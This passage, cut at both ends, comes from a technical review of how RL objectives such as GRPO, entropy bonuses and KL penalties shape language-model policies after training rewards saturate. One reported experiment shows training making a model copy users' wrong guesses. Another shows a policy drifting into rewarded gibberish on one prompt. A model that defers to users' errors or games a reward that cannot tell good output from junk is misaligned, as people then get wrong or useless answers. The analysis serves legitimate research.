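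Here Π\* is the set of policies with the highest expected reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and d^π(s) is the share of time that π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. Training ends at the optimal policy closest to the starting policy, called the *projection* of π₀ onto Π\*. For a single choice, the projection removes the worse options and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, so 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4.

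If the starting policy is uniform, its projection is the optimal policy with the highest entropy, averaged over the states that the policy visits. For a single choice, that means choosing evenly among the best options. In a longer task, the projection can lean toward a best action that leads to states where more actions are equally good. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, had found a related effect with sampled data. An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) on the value estimates of a second model (the critic). Theirs started from a uniform policy and had no entropy bonus and no forced exploration. Their point of comparison is the optimal policy that chooses evenly among the best actions in every state. They proved that, with high probability, the KL divergence from this policy to the current one stays below

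$$\ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

throughout training, where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor, the weight on reward one step later.

With four actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 101, which is loose enough that some good actions could still become extremely rare. But it does keep their probabilities above zero, and it holds without the exact gradients that Müller and Cayci's theorem assumes. The high entropy in both results comes from the uniform start. A pretrained language model starts far from uniform, and the projection would preserve its existing preferences among good answers.

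Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn propose a bigger change, which limits how much any one action can be reinforced. Turner objects that the usual advantage compares a reward with a running estimate of the situation's value. Suppose "wedding" earns 1 and "party" earns 0.5. Each time the model writes "party", the estimate drops, so the next "wedding" again beats the estimate and is reinforced further. This continues indefinitely. Turner's version compares the reward with an estimate for the action taken, so the action gets no more reinforcement once that estimate is correct.

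In the simplest setting, with a table of actions and one step per episode, the final logits are then the starting logits plus the rewards:

$$p_i \;\propto\; p_i(0)\,e^{r_i}$$

This preserves the odds between equally rewarded actions, but it makes the policy's reliability depend on the scale of the reward, which in ordinary training acts much like a learning rate. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and the usual starting point, the ratio between the two rewarded actions stays at 1.5 and training stops with a failure rate of 27%. Multiplying the rewards by ten would bring the failure rate below 0.01%.

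Einhorn tried the method on a tiny transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly put almost all of its probability on the best strategy, alternating between cooperation and defection. The new method kept a mixture in all ten trials, but the mixture varied between trials and may have been moving toward uniform play, which would mean losing what the model had learned from the reward. Turner now doubts the original motivation, that reinforcement learning from human feedback is what makes language models repetitive, but stands by the analysis of the simple case.

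None of these guarantees carries over directly to language models. Trainers mostly use ordinary gradients with an optimizer such as Adam, so they have no reason to expect training to preserve the starting odds. All responses also share one network, so the softmax equations, which give each response its own logit, may not describe well how responses compete.

### Collapse onto one outcome

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) use the same algebra to make a much stronger claim. They argue that maximizing expected reward must eventually concentrate a policy on a few outcomes, even if others are just as good, and that this happens with any exploration method, regularization or optimization algorithm. The natural policy gradient is a counterexample to the claim about optimization algorithms, since it maximizes the same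 expected reward and keeps the odds between tied outcomes fixed.

Their account also overstates how fast the collapse happens. They describe the leader's advantage over its rivals as growing exponentially, which would require the learning signal to stay strong. But the signal between tied successes shrinks with the failure rate, and the lead in the three-response example grows only as the square root of time. Their argument does establish that ordinary softmax training favors the outcome that is already ahead.

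In one of their experiments, a small grid had two equally rewarded exits, with 35 paths leading to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO found both exits early in training. Even with an entropy bonus, it ended up going to the first almost every time, simply because that exit was easier to find by chance.

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of its outcome, which the trainer estimates from the outcome's frequency in the group. If a group has eight correct answers, six giving one valid solution and two giving another, dividing by 0.75 and 0.25 turns their rewards of 1 into 1.33 and 4. After standardization, the six common answers get −0.58 each and the two rare ones get +1.73 each. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from this group, but the modified version pushes the policy toward the rarer solution. In the idealized model, outcome probabilities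 settle in proportion to the original rewards, so rewards of 1, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of one half, one half and zero.

On HypoSpace, a benchmark whose puzzles have many valid answers, the method increased the share of valid answers a trained model could produce over repeated sampling. The share rose from 16.0% to 43.9% for puzzles about cause and effect, from 31.6% to 90.0% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 9.5% to 60.7% for logical rules. In a drug-design task with a fixed budget of evaluations, the method found 7,371 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for an established method. With a stricter cutoff, it found 1,580, compared with 418.

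The gains depend on the settings. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, recovery rose from 17.6% with groups of four to 43.9% with groups of sixteen, but fell to 25.6% with groups of 32 at the same limit on small probabilities. The method also needs a rule for which answers count as the same outcome. If eight different proofs end in the same number and the rule compares only the numbers, the method treats them as one outcome and does nothing to keep the proofs varied. In the grid, the method kept both exits in use, but the policy still settled on a few paths to each.

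### Collapse onto one strategy

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, look for collapse at the level of methods. They count two responses as the same *strategy* if reinforcing either one also reinforces the other and both react similarly to updates on other responses. They measure this with dot products between the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities. On competition-style math problems, the resulting groups roughly matched the solution methods that a separate language model identified.

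One theorem states that GRPO and two of its variants will, with high probability, come to put nearly all of a prompt's probability on one strategy. It applies to typical learning rates and response lengths, as long as accuracy stays between 0 and 1. A second theorem by the same researchers gives the minimum number of usable strategies a model needs for a given accuracy across a set of varied problems. The researchers argue that the concentration on one strategy eventually conflicts with this minimum, and that this conflict explains why accuracy in several of their runs climbed for a while and then dropped abruptly.

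The argument's weak point is the step from few strategies to low accuracy. A policy that always used one correct method on each problem would have perfect accuracy and no variety. The choice among tied policies also can't lower the training reward, since they all earn the same amount. It could lower accuracy on new problems if the surviving method works on the training set but not elsewhere. Huang, Xu and Li themselves report an exception on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where each question has four options and the condition of their second theorem fails.

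The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, another model writes four hints for each problem, each suggesting a different method. During training, the trainer samples separate rollouts for each hint, and an added term slows down the method whose correct answers are gaining probability fastest and speeds up the ones falling behind. On the 2026 AIME, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best of the ordinary training methods, a difference of four problems out of 30. With 128 attempts per problem, the chance of solving a problem at least once was 32.6 percentage points higher than with the best of the other training methods, which is better evidence that the model kept more ways of solving problems.

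The hints alone didn't help, since GRPO with the same hints but without the balancing term stayed at 43.3%. Gains on other tests were smaller. On the math problems, for example, the score rose from 84.3% for the best ordinary method to 86.8%. These results support keeping several solution methods in use during training, whether or not the theory about sudden collapse is right.

### Traits that spread along with success

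Selection can also act on a feature that many different responses share, such as length, a habit of checking results or a tendency to agree with the user. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970. Give each response a score s for the trait, and let T be the policy's average score. Let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then the change in T is

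$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term covers changes in how often the policy produces each response, and the second covers changes in the score of a given response. The second term is zero for any property one can read from the text, since a response that flatters the user does so whichever version of the model wrote it. The rest follows from the definitions, because the new average is the old average of ωs, and ω averages 1.

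Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and that 60% of its right answers include a checking step but only 20% of its wrong ones do. Checking then appears in 40% of all answers. An update raises the share of right answers from 50% to 60% without changing the mix within either kind, so ω is 1.2 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. The covariance between ω and checking is 0.04, so checking rises to 44% of answers, although the reward does not score it directly. Soubki and colleagues call such a feature a *hitchhiker*.

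If training continues this way until every answer is right, checking levels off at 60%, which was its frequency among right answers throughout. The trait spreads because it correlates with reward, and that correlation disappears when all rewards are equal. Under ordinary softmax training, ω also depends on how common each response already is. A trait of the most common kind of success can then rise above its starting frequency among successes, even if it is no more typical of right answers than of wrong ones. This rise also stops once no failures remain.

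Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with a simplified form of GRPO. Each question came with a user's guess, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct guesses varied across runs from 10% to 90%. To measure deference after training, they replaced one wrong guess with another and checked how often the model's answer changed to match the new one. Models trained with guesses that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong guess. Wrong guesses had almost no effect on models trained with guesses that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no guesses.

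The total change calculated from the equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means always copying the guess. Copying was not one of the tied policies here, because copying alone would earn far less than the maximum reward. It still helps a small model that struggles with arithmetic, which earns more by following a guess that is right half the time.

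A second test tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 GRPO updates on grade-school math problems. The researchers froze the layers that produce these features, so that only the mix of responses could change. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became stronger and those associated with wrong answers weaker, while neutral ones mostly stayed the same. The equation's step-by-step estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising after that.

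The equation is true by definition, so the close match in the experiments mainly confirms that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate its terms. Computing ω requires the policy after the update, so the method can account for a change in a trait between two checkpoints but can't predict it before the training step.

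## Entropy bonuses after saturation

An entropy bonus still affects training after the rewards stop differing, because it depends on the policy's probabilities and not on the reward. The trainer maximizes the expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy, usually with a small α such as 0.001, so that the policy keeps trying different outputs. When many policies earn the same expected reward, the most random of them scores highest on this objective.

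### The best policy under a bonus

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\alpha\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another must leave J unchanged. The derivative r(y) − α log π(y) − α therefore has the same value for every output, and solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)/\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')/\alpha}}$$

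The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only optimum, wherever training starts. Outputs with equal rewards get equal probabilities, so the two good responses in the earlier three-response example end up equally likely, although one started out more likely. A KL penalty has a similar optimum, except that it also weights each output by its probability under the reference policy.

A policy that gives every output equal probability can still favor some kinds of behavior, because some kinds include more outputs than others. Suppose the coin agent has 20 steps left after its tenth coin and five possible actions at each step, including standing still. About 95 trillion continuations are possible, all of which earn 1, and the agent stands still throughout in only one of them. The optimal policy under the entropy bonus gives them all equal probability, so the agent almost always wanders.

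The optimum also gives failures some probability, because a reward of 0 still has a weight of e⁰ = 1. With F failing outputs for every successful one, the failure rate is

$$q=\frac{F}{F+e^{1/\alpha}}$$

If F is one million, the policy fails about 0.2% of the time at α = 0.05 and about 98% of the time at α = 0.1. The failure rate rises so much because doubling α reduces the weight of a success from e²⁰, about 485 million, to e¹⁰, about 22,000. Failures make up half of all outputs at α = 1/ln F, which is about 0.07 here.

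*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that, for a policy close to the optimum, the reward lost to an entropy bonus is at most about α times the logarithm of the ratio of possible responses to optimal ones. This bound can be loose. With a million failures per success and α = 0.05, it allows a loss of 0.69, when the true loss is 0.002. But it correctly ties the loss to how rare good outputs are. In a toy problem with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped training when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

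A language model can fail in far more than a million ways. If only one token in 100 keeps an answer correct at each of 1,000 positions, failures outnumber successes by about 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. The optimal policy then fails more often than it succeeds once the entropy coefficient α exceeds about 0.0002, and common settings are higher than that. Real runs can still work because they stop long before reaching the optimum and because a pretrained model starts with almost no probability on most bad tokens.

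The scale of the reward also matters. Near the maximum, standardizing rewards in groups of eight makes the average reward gradient about 2.6 times as large as the true gradient, so α = 0.1 has the effect that α = 0.04 would have without standardization. In the million-to-one example, standardization alone reduces the failure rate from 98% to about three in a million.

### Whole answers and single tokens

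The optimum above concerns the entropy of whole answers. Trainers normally use a quantity that is easier to compute, the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities averaged over all positions in the sampled answers.

The entropy of whole answers equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies along an answer. But the usual per-token bonus only adjusts the probabilities at each position in the sampled answers, and doesn't account for how an early token changes the variety available later. Suppose an answer can begin with token A, which leads to one correct completion, or token B, which leads to 99. A policy that maximizes the entropy of whole answers would choose A 1% of the time, so that all 100 answers are equally likely. The per-token bonus pushes the policy toward choosing A half the time.

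*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the average entropy most trainers log combines successful answers with failed ones and reasoning with formatting, which hides the differences between them. The average also depends on answer length. In the paper's experiments, higher overall entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for better results.

A per-token entropy bonus is risky when answers are long. *TRE* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) argues that the bonus spreads probability across a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, almost all of which are wrong at any given point. Each wrong token gains very little, but together they may gain a noticeable share of the probability, ε. If a single wrong token ruins the answer, an answer of T tokens avoids this with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.1%, that is 60% for 512 tokens and under 2% for 4,096.

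The formula overstates the harm because models can sometimes recover from a bad token, but experiments with PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same trend. On MATH, small bonuses helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus tested hurt when the limit was 4,096 or more. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a bonus weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a 32-token limit and by 64 points with a 512-token limit, wiping out the entire gain from training without the bonus.

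### What the bonus does in a unanimous group

In a unanimous group the reward part of the update is zero, and the bonus acts alone. For a softmax policy, it pushes the logit of each token *k* by

$$\alpha\,p_k\,(-\log p_k - H)$$

where H is the entropy at that position. The sum of these pushes is zero. Tokens that are less likely than e⁻ᴴ gain, and more likely ones lose.

If the policy chooses its usual token at some position 90% of the time, a harmless alternative 9% of the time and a mistake 1% of the time, the pushes are −0.23α, +0.18α and +0.04α. The mistake gains along with the harmless alternative because the formula uses only the tokens' probabilities, not where they lead. If the groups stay unanimous, this continues until mistakes are common enough for one to appear in a group of eight.

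An entropy bonus makes both mistakes and harmless alternatives more likely. The reward then makes the mistakes rarer again, but it doesn't reduce the harmless alternatives. A policy with an entropy bonus therefore keeps changing after it first reaches the maximum reward. It spreads out among the successful options and still makes occasional mistakes, at a rate where the effects of the bonus and the reward balance.

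An entropy bonus can reverse the rich-get-richer selection that occurred while reward was rising. In the example with two good responses and no standardization, a bonus with α = 0.001 is weaker than that selection until the failure rate falls to roughly 0.03%, when the leading response makes up about 95% of successes. After that the bonus is stronger, and the shares slowly return toward one half each. Many runs end before this point, so the bonus may leave most of the earlier selection in place.

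### One problem, 1,024 attempts per step

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) published one of the clearest records of training after saturation. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model specialized in math, on a single problem. Each step sampled eight answers for each of 128 copies of the problem, or 1,024 answers in all. An answer earned 1 if its final result matched the dataset's and 0 otherwise. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty each had a weight of 0.001.

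The problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is taking the cube root of 2,048. The correct answer is about 12.7, but the dataset lists 12.8. The untrained model usually got as far as the cube root. Of its 128 attempts, 58% gave 12.7 and 6% gave 12.8. The researchers picked this problem because the model's accuracy on it varied most during an earlier run on 1,209 problems. Most of the other problems they tried also worked for training, though usually less well.

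Training accuracy on the sail problem leveled off near 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising, which the researchers call *post-saturation generalization*. Between steps 100 and 1,540, the average over six math benchmarks rose by another 3.4 percentage points. When the model trained on a geometry problem instead, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training on the sail problem raised the average from 17.6% to 35.0%, close to the 35.9% that the same model reached when trained on all 1,209 problems.

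The model's answers to the training problem changed greatly over the same period, although their reward did not. By step 500, the model was solving the problem in a short, standard way. Around step 1,300, its solutions became longer and more varied in style, and the entropy rose. By step 1,860, it was writing long strings of fragments from several languages and computer code, with the correct calculation mixed in. It reached this point only after more than a million attempts at the same problem.

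This reward gives the same score to a readable solution and one buried in gibberish. The entropy bonus probably helped produce the gibberish, because unpredictable tokens increase the bonus and don't lower the reward as long as the right answer still appears. The run also included other terms, so the bonus may not have been the only cause. The KL penalty should have favored ordinary text, but it was too weak to prevent the gibberish.

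On test problems, the same model still wrote readable solutions and solved 74% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It also used words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often than before. The strange behavior was mostly confined to the one prompt on which the trainer had repeatedly applied the bonus. A model's answers to a saturated training prompt can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, and vice versa.

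### Which terms mattered

Wang and colleagues then trained on the sail problem with different parts of the objective switched on. The *policy loss* is the part that uses the reward, and *weight decay* steadily shrinks the model's parameters toward zero.

| Terms used in training | Best score on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 |
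| Policy loss | 71.8 |
| Policy loss, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 |
| All four | 74.8 |
| All four, with three times the entropy bonus | 73.6 |
| Policy loss and entropy bonus | 75.6 |

The policy loss accounts for most of the improvement. Weight decay makes no visible difference, which separates this result from *grokking*, which depends strongly on weight decay. In grokking, a network memorizes its training data and begins to generalize only much later.

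Adding the entropy bonus to the policy loss raises the score by 3.8 points, or 19 questions out of 500. This compares the best score from each run, and the sampling error on a score near 75% is about 2 points, so the table alone is weak evidence that the bonus helps. The timing is more informative, because without the bonus the average score over the benchmarks improved little after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points, and sampling training answers at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, added another 0.8.

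In the run with only an entropy bonus, where the reward never opposed it, the score rose from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps, then fell to zero with further training as the outputs became random. (The first row of the table is higher than 36.0% mainly because the training software saves the starting model at a different numerical precision.) Two other models also improved for a few steps, one from 51.0% to 57.2% and the other from 40.8% to 47.8%.

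The test score also depended on which answer to the sail problem was rewarded. With the correct answer, 12.7, the best score was 73.4%. With an absurd number that the model never guessed, the policy loss had nothing to reinforce, and the score was 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy bonus alone. With 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, training accuracy again rose to near 100%, but the test score reached only 57.0%, lower than when the model got no reward at all.

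### The signal that was left

Wang and colleagues found that the gradient of the policy loss stayed above zero after step 100, whereas it would have been zero if the model always succeeded. They suggest that the entropy bonus caused occasional mistakes and kept training accuracy slightly below 100%.

By the earlier formula, about 10 of the 128 groups in each step are still mixed at 99% accuracy, and about one at 99.9%. That adds up to roughly 1,500 to 14,000 mixed groups between step 100 and step 1,540. Because the signal at each step was small but never disappeared, generalization after saturation isn't evidence that the policy learned from groups whose rewards all agree.

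This also explains why a higher temperature could help. It makes failures more common, so more groups contain both successes and failures, even though it adds no term to the objective.

It is less clear why these failures improved answers to other problems. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bonus makes the model try new ways of writing a solution and the policy loss suppresses those that lead to a wrong answer, so the model keeps the variations that preserve sound reasoning. This fits the longer and more varied solutions around step 1,300 better than the later gibberish, which the policy loss did not suppress.

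### How much was formatting

A simpler explanation is that the model could already do the mathematics and only had to learn to present its answers properly. At the start of training, only 60% of its MATH500 responses put a final answer in the box that the grader checks, and about 40% ended in repeated text.

Wang and colleagues tested this by rewarding any answer the grader could read, right or wrong. Training on the sail problem with this reward raised the MATH500 score to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% in the matching run that rewarded correctness. Formatting could explain about 80% of the gain on that test and two-thirds of the average gain over six benchmarks. Even without training, showing a larger model the sail problem with a solution it had written itself raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4%.

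The formatting objection is much weaker for the improvement after saturation. The share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer had already reached 97% by step 60, when the score was 69.8%. By step 1,860 the share had fallen slightly to 94%, but the score had risen to 74.0%. When a separate language model graded the answers without regard to boxes, the score rose by almost the same amount, from 70.6% to 74.6%. So formatting explains most of the early improvement, but probably not the smaller late one.

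### Later tests of the result

Later experiments give clearer evidence that models can learn from very few problems than that they keep learning after saturation. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully selected problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), training on one example often saturated early, made little progress afterwards and did worse than ordinary GRPO on most benchmarks.

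Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained models on eight problems without an entropy bonus and defined saturation as the first step at which the average reward reached 99% of its highest value in the run. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model from the sail experiment, saturated at step 302. By then its MATH500 score had risen by 29.7 points, and it later rose by at most 1.5 more. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters saturated at step 55, after gaining 10.8 points, and did not improve further.

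The two sets of results are compatible. Wang and colleagues also saw little late improvement without an entropy bonus, and their late gains took far more training. They made eight updates per step, or about 11,500 between steps 100 and 1,540. Rahman and colleagues made one update per step and stopped after 496, with fewer than 200 of those after the Qwen model saturated. They showed that late gains are small under ordinary conditions, but they didn't test long runs with an entropy bonus, where Wang and colleagues saw late gains.

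They also found that variety alone doesn't help. The Llama model's answers to math problems stayed more varied than Qwen's, but the model generalized worse. Many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it had memorized the results. The reward didn't distinguish memorized answers from derived ones, so more entropy could have produced more kinds of unsupported reasoning. Training a related Llama model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning made its reasoning support its answers more often. That model saturated later and improved more on new problems.

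*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one-example training worked only when the model was already good at that type of task. On logic puzzles, models quickly learned the training example but did no better on other types of puzzle. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the gains are large for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and smaller for OLMo2 and Llama3, and attributes the difference to benchmark problems in Qwen's pretraining data. If so, the total gains would be a poor measure of new reasoning ability, but this doesn't explain why scores keep rising late in a run.

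With a full training set, success on the training problems can also rise while test scores stay flat. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH for 20 passes through the data. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but its score on held-out problems stayed near 72%.

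### Steering entropy toward a target

A fixed bonus is hard to tune. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), too small a weight lets the policy become nearly deterministic, and too large a weight makes it excessively random. The usable range can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a weight of 0.001 caused no runaway entropy growth in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers chose 0.005 to study such growth. The right weight can also change during a run. In one of Shen's GRPO runs with a constant weight, entropy was stable for about 200 steps and then began to swing widely.

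Shen therefore adjusts the weight α automatically, raising it when entropy falls below a lower limit set by the trainer and reducing it when entropy exceeds an upper one. The method, called AEnt, also calculates entropy over only the most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Huang, Lu and colleagues similarly restrict the calculation to either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. If only one token qualifies, the bonus at that position is zero. Both methods outperformed the ordinary bonus in their tests.

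This restriction changes which of the policies tied at maximum reward the bonus favors. An ordinary bonus favors randomness over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that produce gibberish. A restricted bonus spreads probability only among continuations that are already likely under the model, so the policy keeps more of the pretrained model's habits.

Other methods control entropy without an added term, by changing how much each answer or token counts in the reward part of the update. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reweights each token's advantage according to whether reinforcing that token would raise or lower entropy. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) filter whole answers. They show that reinforcing an answer that already has high probability under the model usually lowers entropy,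 and that penalizing such an answer usually raises it. Their method, Entrocraft, drops answers with positive advantages when entropy is below the target range, and answers with negative advantages when entropy is above it.

A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5% on three math benchmarks when trained with Entrocraft, compared with 47.2% with plain GRPO and 47.0% with an ordinary entropy bonus. Entrocraft's advantage lasted in longer training. After 400,000 training samples, the model scored 16.2% on the 2025 AIME with Entrocraft and 9.4% without it.

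A method that only selects or reweights advantages has no effect when they are all zero. Li and colleagues ran into this problem before full saturation. When they held the entropy target constant, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples, which they attribute to failures becoming scarcer. The steps meant to raise entropy then relied on very few answers. Lowering the target gradually worked better, and a linear decrease worked best, because it required fewer of those steps late in training.

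Unlike Entrocraft, AEnt still applies its bonus in unanimous groups, where every output gets the same reward. If entropy is below the lower limit, the coefficient α keeps rising to its maximum, even though the rewards don't indicate which new outputs are good. Clipping also affects entropy but, like Entrocraft, depends on nonzero advantages. To maintain variety on a prompt that the policy always solves, a trainer therefore has to use an added term, which will eventually bring back some failures unless it is weak or limited to safe alternatives.

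## KL penalties and the pull of the reference policy

A KL penalty also continues to change the policy once all rewards are equal, but it favors the reference policy's behavior instead of randomness. Among the policies that earn the maximum reward, it therefore selects the one closest to the reference, though training may stop long before reaching that policy.

### The best policy under the penalty

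For a single prompt, the trainer maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

As with the entropy bonus, the derivative must have the same value for every output at the maximum. Here it is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, so

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

The title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* fits this formula, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another gives a ratio that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine closely:

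$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If both outputs succeed, the last factor is 1, so successful outputs keep the proportions they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. In the earlier three-response example, the good responses started with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, so if the starting policy is the reference, they end up with 60% and 40% of the successes.

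A binary reward multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β):

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;e^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference policy succeeds 30% of the time, the optimal policy fails 24% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 0.01% of the time at β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches the *reference conditioned on success*, which is the reference policy with its failures removed. If the reference is the starting policy, this is the projection that natural policy gradient reaches without a penalty. *TailSFT* (2026) uses the same distribution as an explicit target for supervised training. At β = 0 exactly, however, all policies that earn the maximum reward are again optimal, and which one training reaches depends on the path it takes.

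GX-Chen and colleagues describe this objective as designed to collapse. If the reference makes one correct answer 15 times as likely as another, so does the optimum, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. The optimum fails to spread probability more evenly across correct answers, but it doesn't lose variety relative to the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding β times the log of the reference ratio to the reward of the rarer answer. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.04 for the second response makes the two equally likely.

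With a KL penalty at any β above zero, the optimal policy still gives some probability to every successful output of the reference policy. Sinha and colleagues argue that the penalty merely opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning, which is a fair warning about finite training. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) tested GRPO on a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, and found that it kept both regions in use at every positive β they tried.

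Huang, Xu and Li also argue that the KL penalty can't prevent collapse onto one strategy, but their calculation depends on one strategy earning more than the rest. Suppose one proof method always works and another works 95% of the time. If each method's average reward is fixed, the optimal policy at β = 0.01 multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the first method over the second by e⁵, or about 148. If the policy can instead learn to avoid the second method's failures, optimizing over whole answers multiplies those odds by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

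### What the penalty does in a unanimous group

Write π⁺ for the policy's distribution over its successes and π⁻ for its distribution over its failures. The divergence then splits into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})+p\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+\|\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}})+(1-p)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^-\|\pi^-_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first part of the divergence compares only the success rates of the policy and the reference, and it is zero when they are equal. The second is zero when the policy's successes have the same mix as the reference's. A penalty on the whole divergence therefore pulls the policy back toward both the reference's mix of successes and its failure rate.

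For a softmax policy, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradient of the penalty, from which the push on the logit of output *k* is

$$-\beta\,p_k\left(\log\frac{p_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},k}}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

When ordinary training has cut the three-response policy's failures to 1%, its probabilities are about 0.82, 0.17 and 0.01, compared with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the reference. The penalty's pushes on the three responses are −0.20β, +0.16β and +0.05β, so it makes the leading success less likely and both the other success and the failure more likely. With groups of eight, only the 7.7% of groups that still contain a failure counteract the push toward failure.

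Those mixed groups also favor the leading success. With β = 0.001 and no standardization, they widen its lead faster than the penalty narrows it until the failure rate drops to roughly 0.02%, which takes about 40 times as long as reaching 1%. If a run stops earlier, the policy is still moving away from the reference's proportions when training ends.

### Where reward and penalty balance

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where GRPO with a KL penalty settles. In each round of this model, the trainer computes standardized advantages from the latest policy, then solves for the best policy under a penalty toward the original reference. Leaving out a small constant in the denominator, the success rate in round *n* satisfies

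$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the rewards. It shrinks as success becomes more common, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. With p_ref = 0.3 and β = 1, the success rate rises from 30% to 79% in one round and passes 99.9% in the ninth. Without standardization, the optimal policy would fail 46% of the time. Mroueh proves that any success rate at which this process settles is higher than the reference policy's.

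The formula assumes very large groups, which always contain a few failures. In groups of eight, all the responses often earn the same reward, and in the same example the reward and the penalty then balance at a failure rate of about 22%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the approach to equilibrium in continuous time. For a perfect checker, their equation for the failure rate q is

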